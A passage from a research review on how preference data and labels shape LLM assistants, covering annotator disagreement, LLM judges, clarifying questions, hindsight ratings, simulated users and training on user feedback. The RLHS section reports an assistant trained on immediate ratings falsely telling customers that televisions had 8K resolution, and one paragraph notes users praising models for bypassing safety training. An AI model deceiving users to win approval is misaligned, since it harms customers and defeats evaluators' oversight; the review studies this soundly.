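Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, give a reason to doubt that unclear requests cause most disagreement. They had the same 33 annotators rate 720 examples in two ways, by scoring each answer separately and by choosing between two answers. Disagreement on an example in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement on it in the other. If unclear requests were the main cause, the same examples should have divided the annotators both times. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few examples are ambiguous under every method of rating.

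Their result is less decisive than it sounds. Only two people rated each example, so the measure of disagreement is noisy, which lowers the correlation. Also, half the examples concerned harmlessness. Still, annotators often contradicted themselves when the format changed, making the same choice in only 60% of cases (counting "no preference" as a choice), so some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified may have had no lasting cause.

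LLM judges were no more cautious with pairs that divided people. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8% of these pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On underspecified requests, a judge scored answers that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked a clarifying question 6.94. An assistant trained on such scores would learn not to ask, as the formal model of the boiler request predicts when raters settle on one reading.

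Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores, extending the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Given one pair that divided raters and one that didn't, the best of these models identified the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. A developer could use these predictions to choose requests for closer review, but would miss many divisive pairs.

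### Tests with newer judges and longer profiles

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer judges can use a fuller account of the requester, combining 24 questions with 288 invented profiles to produce 165,888 comparisons. The best judge chose the right answer 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% with a full one, which contained around 200 statements about the person's values and four about preferred style. Given only the relevant statements, the best judges scored over 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only questions on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with those statements. The comparison still suggests that judges struggle to find the relevant fact among many others. An assistant with a tenant's entire chat history would need to notice the three phone calls among hundreds of other details.

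Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, kept the answers fixed, as in the cleanest comparison by Malaviya and colleagues, but measured safety. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 then rated the answers on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific fictional person described in a profile. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles. Answers that scored about 5 for a generic user scored about 3 for highly vulnerable people and 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability.

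This pattern makes it unlikely that the judge simply became stricter whenever it saw a profile. The judge might still mark down any advice to a vulnerable person, dangerous or not. The researchers did not validate the scores against human experts, so the scores are better evidence that the judge's verdict depends on who is asking than that the answers were unsafe.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more. They added up to five facts about the person to each request and generated new answers. One version used facts that a separate group of people said they would be likely to disclose, and the other used facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither version fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the profile.

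Context can also improve a judge's predictions even if the judge doesn't understand it, and a developer who checks only accuracy would miss this. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of reward models that see a user's past choices. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every past choice, the models seldom changed their predictions, even though seeing the past choices had improved their accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models may rely on shortcuts, such as what the user previously asked about.

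### Invented contexts and requesters' own

In most of these experiments, a model or a professional made up the requester. If raters change their verdict when given the added context, that shows they respond to context, but not that their original verdict was wrong for anyone who actually sent the request. For example, raters should choose differently if they are told that the tenant plans a complaint than if they are told that she is friends with her landlord, but neither choice would show what an actual tenant wanted.

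For the same reason, the share of verdicts that change doesn't measure how often raters without context are wrong in practice. Suppose these raters always choose the friendly draft, and 70% of tenants want it. If researchers invent equal numbers of tenants who want a friendly letter and tenants who want to complain, context changes half the verdicts, but with real tenants it would change only 30%. Pitis and colleagues gave every pair of responses one context favouring each response, which is ideal for testing a judge but doesn't measure how common each intent is.

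Researchers can check some verdicts against a correct answer. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes an experiment that gave safety judges short explanations of unfamiliar terms, such as regional expressions, and checked whether the changed verdicts were more accurate. For a tenant's email to a landlord, the closest equivalent to a correct answer is the tenant's own judgement.

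Requesters' own statements of intent would probably change fewer verdicts, on average, than invented contexts do. Malaviya and colleagues selected queries and follow-up questions for which context seemed important. Many real requesters would add details that make no difference, or have no preference on most of the nine questions. But requesters would also mention things a model could not guess from the wording, such as the three phone calls. Experiments with invented contexts may therefore overestimate how often raters are wrong and still miss some of their worst mistakes.

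Earlier messages in a conversation provide real context, so experimenters don't have to invent it. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), removing the earlier conversation and resending only the last message produced a materially different answer in an estimated 44.7% of cases. An LLM judge decided which differences were material, and the experiment compared answers, not raters' verdicts. The result still suggests that raters who see only the last message will often judge without information that shaped the answer.

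Wakeling and colleagues had real requesters but no raters without context, and Malaviya and colleagues had such raters but no real requesters. An experiment could include both. Requesters would write down what they want before they see any answers, a step missing from HUMAINE, and then rate the answers themselves. One group of raters would see only the request, a second would also see the requester's note, and a third would see a note from someone else who had made a similar request. The third group would show whether a note helps merely because it gives raters a checklist.

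The researchers would then measure how often each group agreed with the requester. If the second group agreed much more often than the other two, developers could improve their preference data by collecting a sentence or two of context with each request. If it agreed only slightly more often, the remaining disagreement would come from taste, noise or things requesters hadn't thought to write down. More detailed notes for outside raters would then be a poor substitute for requesters' own ratings.

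## Training experiments that judge an answer by what happens next

A developer can let the conversation continue and check whether the tenant ends up with the email she needs, instead of giving a rater a note about what she meant. Several research groups have trained models on labels based on such outcomes. They change the labels and then measure what the trained model does, so their experiments can show cause and effect more directly than comparisons of ratings can.

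### Whether preference training reduces questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model ask fewer questions. They took conversations between people, cut them off just before a turn by an emotional supporter, a teacher or a persuader, and had a model write that turn. GPT-4 then classified both the original turn and the model's, labelling a turn as a clarification if it checked the meaning of something already said and as a follow-up if it asked for more information.

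To look for a cause, they trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on demonstrations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. They also compared versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences, either with DPO or with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows what share of turns in the emotional support conversations contained each kind of question.

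| Who wrote the turn | Follow-up | Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B, demonstrations only | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 7B, demonstrations only | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 7B after DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama 7B after PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% |

Follow-up questions fell by 20% to 26% in all three comparisons. Clarifications did not fall consistently, and they were so rare that the changes could easily be due to chance.

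For underspecified requests, the fall in follow-ups may matter more. In Shaikh and colleagues' test, a question that sounds awkward after "OK" is probably a clarification. "OK, is this your first message, or do you need a record for a complaint?" sounds natural, so the question that would help the tenant counts as a follow-up, the kind that became rarer.

Preference training also made the timing of clarifications less like people's. Llama's agreement with human supporters on when to clarify fell from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.07 on the usual agreement scale. A possible reason is that preferred answers in the preference data were less likely to contain questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred answers contained one, compared with 18.4% of rejected answers.

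These models are old, and later evidence is less direct. The LLM judge in *Diverging Preferences* scored clarifying questions well below answers that covered several readings. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the questions a benchmark labelled ambiguous. Both findings fit the idea that preference training discourages clarifying questions, but neither isolates its effect.

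### Labels that wait for the requester's reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that raters usually judge too early. A rater who compares a direct answer with a clarifying question sees only one complete answer, because the exchange that the question starts hasn't finished. They instead use double-turn labels, assigned to the question after the requester has replied and the assistant has answered.

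They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, each with one or more correct answers from human annotators. A question about football, for example, can have one answer for fans of American football and another for fans of soccer. The procedure creates a simulated user for each answer:

1. The assistant produces six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question. The model playing the user sees the original question, the clarifying question and the answer this user expects.
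3. A second model reads each exchange and gives that user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they expected. The direct answer, which is the same for everyone, scores the share of users it satisfies.
5. The scores rank the candidates, with ties going to the direct answer so that the assistant doesn't learn to ask needlessly. DPO then trains the assistant on the resulting pairs.

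The score of a clarifying question is therefore the fraction of users who get an answer that exactly matches the one they expect.

Double-turn labels avoid the pooling error of ordinary votes because they average how well the assistant serves each user. But they assign exactly one user to each distinct answer, so a rare interpretation of the request counts as much as a common one. With one simulated tenant for each email, a good clarifying question would rank above the friendly draft even if only 1% of real tenants needed the formal notice.

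The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B and tested them on 1,960 questions. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The main measure, F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the expected answers that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has three expected answers and the model gives one of them and nothing else, precision (P) is 1, recall (R) is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. When the model asks a clarifying question first, an answer counts only if it goes to the user who wanted it. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

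| Training | How often it asks | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Never | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Demonstrations of clarifying questions | Always | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO on standard labels | Always | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO on double-turn labels | Always | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Free to ask or answer, DPO on double-turn labels | 56–61% of the time | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

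Among the models that always ask, those trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on standard labels. The paper's abstract reports this as a gain of about 5%. The standard labels came from Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single responses.

Since both of those models ask every time, the gain shows that double-turn labels teach a model to ask better questions, but not whether standard labels discourage asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi "speculate" that standard rating causes assistants to assume one reading and answer at once. To test this, they would have needed to train two identical models that were free to ask or answer, one with standard labels and one with double-turn labels, and compare how often each asked.

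They report only the double-turn version of that model. After preference training, the version built on Llama 2 asked a clarifying question about 56% of the time, up from 12%. The versions built on the other two base models asked 57% to 61% of the time, up from 40% to 43%. Training on labels based on the outcome can therefore teach a model to ask, but the effect of standard labels on the same model is unknown.

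Looking a turn ahead may not explain all of the 5-point gain either, because double-turn labels also use the expected answers, which Starling never saw. The gain was larger on unambiguous questions (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0 points), although an unambiguous question has no competing readings to resolve. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general.

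But the simulated users knew the answer they were expecting and may have hinted at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but that would not remove every hint. A real user who asks when a film came out can say which film she means, but she can't hint at the year because she doesn't know it.

The abstract also reports a 3% gain in deciding when to ask. A direct answer counts as the right choice if the question is unambiguous and the model's direct answer would be correct. With Llama 2, the double-turn model made the right choice 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a model prompted to reason about ambiguity, 57.7% for a model trained separately to make the decision, and 55.4% for choosing at random. But it matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice and 59.0% for the separately trained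 model.

The model seems to have learned a little about when asking would improve its answers and almost nothing about which questions people find ambiguous. This would help explain why it asked more than half the time but got only 27% to 37% of the F1 improvement that came from always asking.

### Rewards over several simulated turns

One reply may be enough to settle a factual question, but a document or a program often takes several rounds. In CollabLLM, Wu, Galley and colleagues reward a response m according to the conversations that could follow it:

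MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, later turns | g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal, and E is the average over simulated continuations. R is the score for a whole conversation. It is the sum of a measure of how well the final result meets the goal and an LLM judge's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1, minus a length penalty of min(λ × tokens, 1). A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

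The penalty lowers the reward according to how much the user has to read and write. For coding and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so a question and reply that add 100 tokens lower the reward by 0.05, while a correct solution earns 1. A question is therefore worth asking even if it improves the result only modestly.

During training, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. The researchers sampled three continuations of each candidate response, each with up to two further turns. They then ranked the candidates by their average score across these continuations and used the rankings to train Llama 3.1 8B.

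An example from CollabLLM shows why it matters when an answer is judged. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user wanted. CollabLLM asks about such choices first. A judge that rated the immediate responses for helpfulness preferred the finished but wrong code, while the question scored much higher on the multi-turn reward.

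A wider comparison on document editing provides some of the evidence missing from the experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi. Wu, Galley and colleagues trained models on the same combined score but with different amounts of look-ahead. Models trained with one to three turns of look-ahead produced better documents in shorter conversations, and scored higher for interactivity, than models trained on immediate rewards. This is good evidence that label timing affects how an assistant behaves. But the interactivity score comes from an LLM judge and covers more than clarifying questions, so it is a rough measure of how often the model asks them.

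In simulated conversations, one version of CollabLLM solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, while the same base model instructed to ask questions solved 12.5%. CollabLLM also passed 13.0% of coding tests, compared with 11.0% for the instructed model, and its documents scored 36.8 for overlap with the target text, compared with 35.0. The reported average improvement of 18.5% in task performance is relative, so it looks larger than these absolute gains of about two to four points.

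The researchers also tested the assistant with 201 crowd workers, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model, and average satisfaction was 17.6% higher. The requesters gave these ratings themselves, so they are more relevant than an outside judge's scores, but the workers chose their topics from a fixed list and may not have needed the documents.

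### Ratings after the outcome is known

A requester can be happy with an answer and still be worse off for using it. The tenant might like the friendly draft, send it, and learn a month later that her complaint has failed because the council requires proof of a formal request. A rating she gave at the end of the conversation would reflect only her satisfaction at the time.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants on hindsight ratings, given after the consequences of using an answer are known or simulated. They distinguish two estimates of an answer's usefulness. Foresight value is the outcome the evaluator expects after talking to the assistant, so the assistant can raise it by making the evaluator too optimistic. Hindsight value comes from a separate model of what would actually happen. The assistant's claims can still influence what the user decides to do, but not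 how good the result looks.

Their main test was a simulated shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant can see the details of three products that the customer can't see. In each training example:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant, then picks a product or leaves without buying.
2. The simulation reveals whether the chosen product has the required feature.
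3. A simulated evaluator, who now knows the outcome, compares the interaction with another one and picks the better.
4. Those preferences train the assistant, through either DPO or PPO.

Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customer, the evaluator and the outcomes, producing 10,000 training preferences for each task. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on preferences that the same evaluator gave before learning the outcome. As that training progressed, satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell. In one example, an assistant trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, whereas the assistant trained on preferences given after the outcome correctly replied that none did.

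Two hundred people then played the customer, half with each assistant. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again and decided whether to return it. The researchers scored a purchase that failed the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. To score a suitable purchase, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid.

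| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants. Immediate ratings from requesters would therefore have missed the problem, even though the requesters knew exactly what they wanted. The fault resembles deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' formal model, because in both cases an evaluator who can't check an answer overestimates it.

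Liang and colleagues tested misleading answers to clear requests, not misread requests. Their customers had stated requirements, and the simulation used those requirements to judge the outcome. Hindsight can expose a misreading only if the simulation includes what the requester meant. For the boiler email, a simulator given only the request would probably predict that the landlord sends a plumber, and the friendly draft would get an excellent hindsight rating.

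### Agents that ask before they act

An assistant acting as an agent, for example by changing a company's software, can do a lot of work after misunderstanding a request before the requester sees any of it. Researchers have therefore begun to train agents to ask clarifying questions before they start.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an agent that questions a simulated user before it begins a software task. The researchers analysed 700 underspecified tasks using Shapley values to find out which information was worth asking for. The Shapley value of a type of information, such as how to reproduce a fault, is the average change in the agent's performance when it gains that information, taken over different combinations of the other types. The researchers also studied which questions users could answer, because asking for the right detail doesn't help if the user doesn't know it. The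 training rewards combine both findings.

This is a more realistic objective than asking whichever question would help most. The tenant can say whether she has already phoned, but she may not know what form of notice the council accepts.

*SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when to ask questions and what to ask. The researchers report that their agents complete more tasks in shorter conversations, which could happen if an early question prevents several later corrections.

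Other rewards depend on the question itself instead of its consequences. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains one model to decide whether a question about an image lacks necessary context and another to write the clarifying question. Part of the second model's reward depends on whether its question is concise, follows a pattern such as starting with "what" or "which", and contains a relevant keyword such as "country" or "city". This part is easy to compute because it doesn't require a simulated reply. But a question can contain the right keyword without getting the information the assistant needs, so this measures usefulness less well than checking whether the final answer improves.

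Automated tests of the finished software have a different weakness. An agent that asks a real requester what they want, and correctly follows the answer, could fail the tests if the person who wrote them didn't have that intent in mind.

### The cost of a question

The obvious objection to all of this is that people use assistants to save time and don't want to answer questions first. Suppose a question takes c seconds to read and answer, a wrong draft takes d seconds to notice and correct, and the first draft would be wrong with probability p. If the question always leads to a correct draft, it saves time on average when

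p × d > c

If a question takes 20 seconds and a correction takes two minutes, asking saves time when more than one in six drafts would be wrong. The threshold is lower when a requester might not notice the mistake until after she has sent the email.

Wu, Galley and colleagues measured how long people spent on a task. Crowd workers using CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those using the untrained model, saving about three minutes on a task of roughly half an hour. They finished 15.6% faster than those whose assistant was only instructed, not trained, to be proactive and ask questions. These figures imply that the instruction alone slowed people by about 6%. One participant complained that the instructed assistant kept asking the same questions.

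Shaikh and colleagues had a similar problem when they told GPT-3.5 to ask questions carefully and not to overdo it. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its turns, compared with 28% for human supporters, and it still didn't ask for clarification at the points where people did.

The time saving is encouraging, but the study probably favoured CollabLLM. Every participant had to complete at least eight turns with the assistant, so nobody could stop after one good answer. A question is less of a burden in a conversation that has to continue anyway. The tenant wants one short email, so even a good question could double the number of exchanges she needs.

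Training can also lead to too many requests for clarification. On the benchmark with labelled ambiguous questions, CollabLLM's training raised the share of ambiguous questions that received such a request from 16% to 53%, and the share of unambiguous ones from 10% to 28%. At these rates, training adds more needless requests than useful ones unless at least a third of questions are ambiguous. Malaviya and colleagues classified about 2% of the benchmark queries they sorted as ambiguous and 18% as incomplete.

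Those rates may not apply to an assistant trained for the purpose, since this version of CollabLLM was trained on coding tasks and the benchmark used questions about short texts. A needless question may also do much less harm than a wrong answer. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how often an assistant asks when it doesn't need to, as well as how often it asks when it should.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

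The main training experiments rely on simulated users whose goals the researchers set. For document editing, Wu, Galley and colleagues gave the simulated user the finished document as its goal. They instructed it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and provide any necessary information when asked. Under those rules, a relevant question nearly always gets a useful reply, whereas real requesters may ignore the question, misunderstand it or not yet know the answer.

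Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people dealing with the same agent on 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom expressed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people were more likely to object. The researchers conclude that this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

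An index from 0 to 100 combined several measures of behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. Simulators also rated the agent too highly, which matters if the same model supplies the training reward. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale.

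The study probably understates the difference for underspecified requests, because the human participants were also playing customers and had a written description of what to ask for. It therefore compares how people and models communicate a known intent, and leaves out people who work out what they want as they go along. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap in coding and writing tasks too. The 24 simulators it compared missed some real behaviours and invented others.

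Training with unrealistic simulated users can still be useful. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of the same assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a model instructed to act like a user. Another, built from the same model, was also trained on people's messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Everything else stayed the same, including the LLM judges that provided the reward. In the final test, 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them.

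| Comparison | First assistant's win rate among people |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% (±4.2) |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against the original assistant | 58.1% (±3.8) |
| Trained with the simulator based on real messages, against trained with the role-playing simulator | 57.3% (±3.8) |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people, even though it raised the assistant's reward in simulated conversations. LLM judges favoured both trained assistants more than people did, giving them win rates of 55.4% and 68.4% against the original, so a developer relying on those judges would have expected the role-playing simulator to help.

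This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which trained with a role-playing simulator and still did better with real people. The studies differ in their models, rewards and tasks, so the reason is hard to identify, but the difference in tasks may explain it. CollabLLM's simulated users had a specific document to produce, and its human participants were also writing documents. Suh and colleagues covered open-ended conversation of all kinds, where a simulated user has more opportunities to behave unrealistically.

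Learning from real messages doesn't guarantee a realistic simulator for every task, though. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on user messages in a similar way, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, lower than many general-purpose models given role-playing instructions. Casual chatbot conversations may be poor training data for simulating a customer returning an order, and a small model may fail to retain the details of its task.

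The experiment by Suh and colleagues also leaves the problem of hidden intent partly unsolved. Their judges knew each simulated user's intent while the assistant did not, which is a clear improvement on rating with no context. But a language model wrote those intents by reading each real conversation and summarising what the user wanted. The model was also an outsider interpreting someone else's request, though it had more text than a rater who sees only the first message. If the tenant never mentioned the council, the summary would leave out her complaint, and both the simulated user and the judges would treat the friendly email as what she wanted.

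## Evidence from training on users' own feedback

The tenant knows whether the email to her landlord is the one she needed. If the assistant gives her the friendly draft, she can vote against it, reply that she needs a formal notice with a deadline, or give up and write the notice herself. Only she knows about the three phone calls and the planned complaint. A developer that records her response gets a judgement without paying for it or having anyone guess her intent.

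Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own requests, partly because they often know the subject better than a hired annotator. The main drawback they name is quality control. A developer can test contractors with questions whose answers it already knows, or by asking for the same rating twice, but it can't test users this way because they choose what to ask. Users also lose nothing by clicking at random to dismiss a pop-up.

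### What votes, replies and actions reveal

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the service sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. These votes record what the requester liked but not why. The tenant's thumbs-down would look the same whether she needed a formal notice or disliked the remark about the weather.

A correction in the user's next message reveals more. A user who replies "Make it formal and give him 14 days" identifies two things the first draft lacked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages from more than a million WildChat conversations. Of the messages after the first in each conversation, about 36% were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, and fewer than 2% were praise.

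Feedback may be more common than that. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the first follow-up messages. The sample is small, and much of the difference probably comes from how the papers defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request as negative feedback, while Jin and colleagues counted a substantially reformulated one as a new request.

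Users' actions can provide labels without any comment from them, as when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code or deletes it an hour later. Nearly everyone who sees a suggestion produces such labels, including people who would never vote. But a user can use an output without being well served by it, and the developer sees only what happens inside its own product. A tenant who copies the friendly draft into her email program and rewrites half of it there would look satisfied to the developer.

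Votes and replies come from a minority of users who differ from the rest. Suppose 100 tenants receive the friendly draft and 70 of them wanted it. If 2% of the satisfied tenants praise it and 40% of the others complain, the developer receives about 1 message of praise and 12 complaints. A developer who relied on those counts alone would send everyone the formal notice, which suits 30 tenants instead of 70. Dividing each count by its response rate would recover the true numbers, but the developer doesn't know the rates because tenants who don't respond don't reveal whether they were satisfied.

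Persistent users are also heavily overrepresented. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were further attempts with feedback, so one determined person can supply many corrections, while someone who leaves after a bad first answer supplies none. People who don't realise an answer is wrong don't correct it either. For example, a tenant who doesn't know the council wants proof of a formal request has no reason to object to the friendly draft.

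Praise is also biased. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where people go to test models, and many of its praised requests were attempts to get round a model's safety training. In WildChat, where people more often bring everyday tasks, praised requests were the best written. Praise can therefore mean different things on different services.

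### Turning replies into preference pairs

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built two training methods from WildChat. The first uses the user's reply:

1. GPT-4o finds a message in which the user tries again with feedback.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant being trained, revises its previous answer to take account of the message.
3. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.
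4. A reward model discards pairs in which it scores the revision below the original, and a second filter removes other low-quality pairs.
5. DPO trains the assistant on the remaining pairs. The input also includes a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences that a model has written from their earlier conversations.

The users had been talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's answers, so they had Llama write replacements. The complaints in the data are therefore about different answers from the ones in the training pairs. Many may still be relevant because Llama was given the surrounding conversation when generating the replacements.

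Their second method covers requests that got no reply. Llama generates 64 candidate answers, a reward model given the persona scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair. The researchers call these scores user-based rewards, but they come from an outside rater with some context, not from users. That context helps the tenant only if her earlier conversations mention the boiler.

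To test the results, the researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read the user's earlier conversations, then compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often o3 judged the new answer better when the assistant was given only the current conversation.

| Training | Fit to the person | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
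| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Answers rewritten without the user's reply | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Answers rewritten using the user's reply | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Training on rewrites that used the user's reply raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points over the untrained model. Training on rewrites made without the reply raised it by 13.8 points, so the reply itself contributed a useful but much smaller gain of about 6 points. On two benchmarks with no particular user to satisfy, the reply added 1.2 points on Arena-Hard and 0.5 points to the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. The uncorrected AlpacaEval gain was 7.5 points, so most of it probably came from longer answers.

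Filtering mattered far more. Training on the users' corrections improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering, but by 2.5 points without it. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict what the user asked for earlier. These are good reasons to filter, but the filter is an outside rater that can overrule the requester. If it rates friendly emails to landlords more highly, as most people would, it could discard the pair in which the tenant said the email should not be friendly.

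Ten people who had not written the requests also compared answers in 50 conversation turns each. They preferred the two trained assistants to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They compared the trained assistants only with the untrained one, so their votes don't show what the users' replies added.

The researchers also found a benefit in a setting where users' intent was clear. They simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not compare these revisions with ones made without the hint, so some of the gain may come from letting the model try again.

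### Corrections that made answers worse

Liu and colleagues ran a simpler test with less encouraging results. They collected requests that had led to negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request and the user's complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate one set or the other. Each set had about 20,000 conversations.

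The researchers tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers to both.

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
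| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and lowered them in all four on WildBench. Training Vicuna on answers that took account of complaints left its WildBench score below the 26.0 it had started with.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The targeted answers may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, a model that has learned to infer what users leave unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely, which would matter on WildBench because its requests are more fully specified.

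The second explanation seems more likely because the training input left out the user's complaint. When the tenant complains, GPT-4o-mini writes the formal notice, which is right for her. But the training example pairs that notice with only her original sentence, so a model that imitates it learns to write formal notices for everyone who asks for an email about a boiler. This kind of training is safe when any user would make the same complaint, such as that the code doesn't run, but when a complaint depends on one person's situation, the model learns to respond as if everyone shared that situation.

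Results from a reward model fit this account. The model compared pairs of new answers to requests from the LMSYS conversations, one written with the user's complaint available and one without. It rated the answer written with the complaint higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. The complaint had evidently changed the answers in ways that made sense only to someone who knew what the user wanted, although even then they were no better on average than answers written without it.

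Some of the messages treated as feedback probably contained none. With the prompt used to detect feedback, GPT-4o-mini was right about 61% of the messages it flagged in fully labelled conversations, and it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, a training method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Using it to encourage praised answers and discourage criticised ones lowered Vicuna's WildBench score and barely changed its MT-Bench score.

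These results conflict less with those of Jin and colleagues than the headline results suggest, because both groups found that unfiltered corrections add little. Jin and colleagues made the corrections more useful by discarding the bad ones and including the persona in the input, so the assistant had at least some information about whose preferences it was learning.

### Adjusting an answer word by word

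Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing new answers altogether. Let x be the conversation so far, y the assistant's answer and o the user's next message. The model calculates how likely it was to produce each token of its answer, then does so again with o added to the prompt as a hint. The training signal for token i is the difference

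log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

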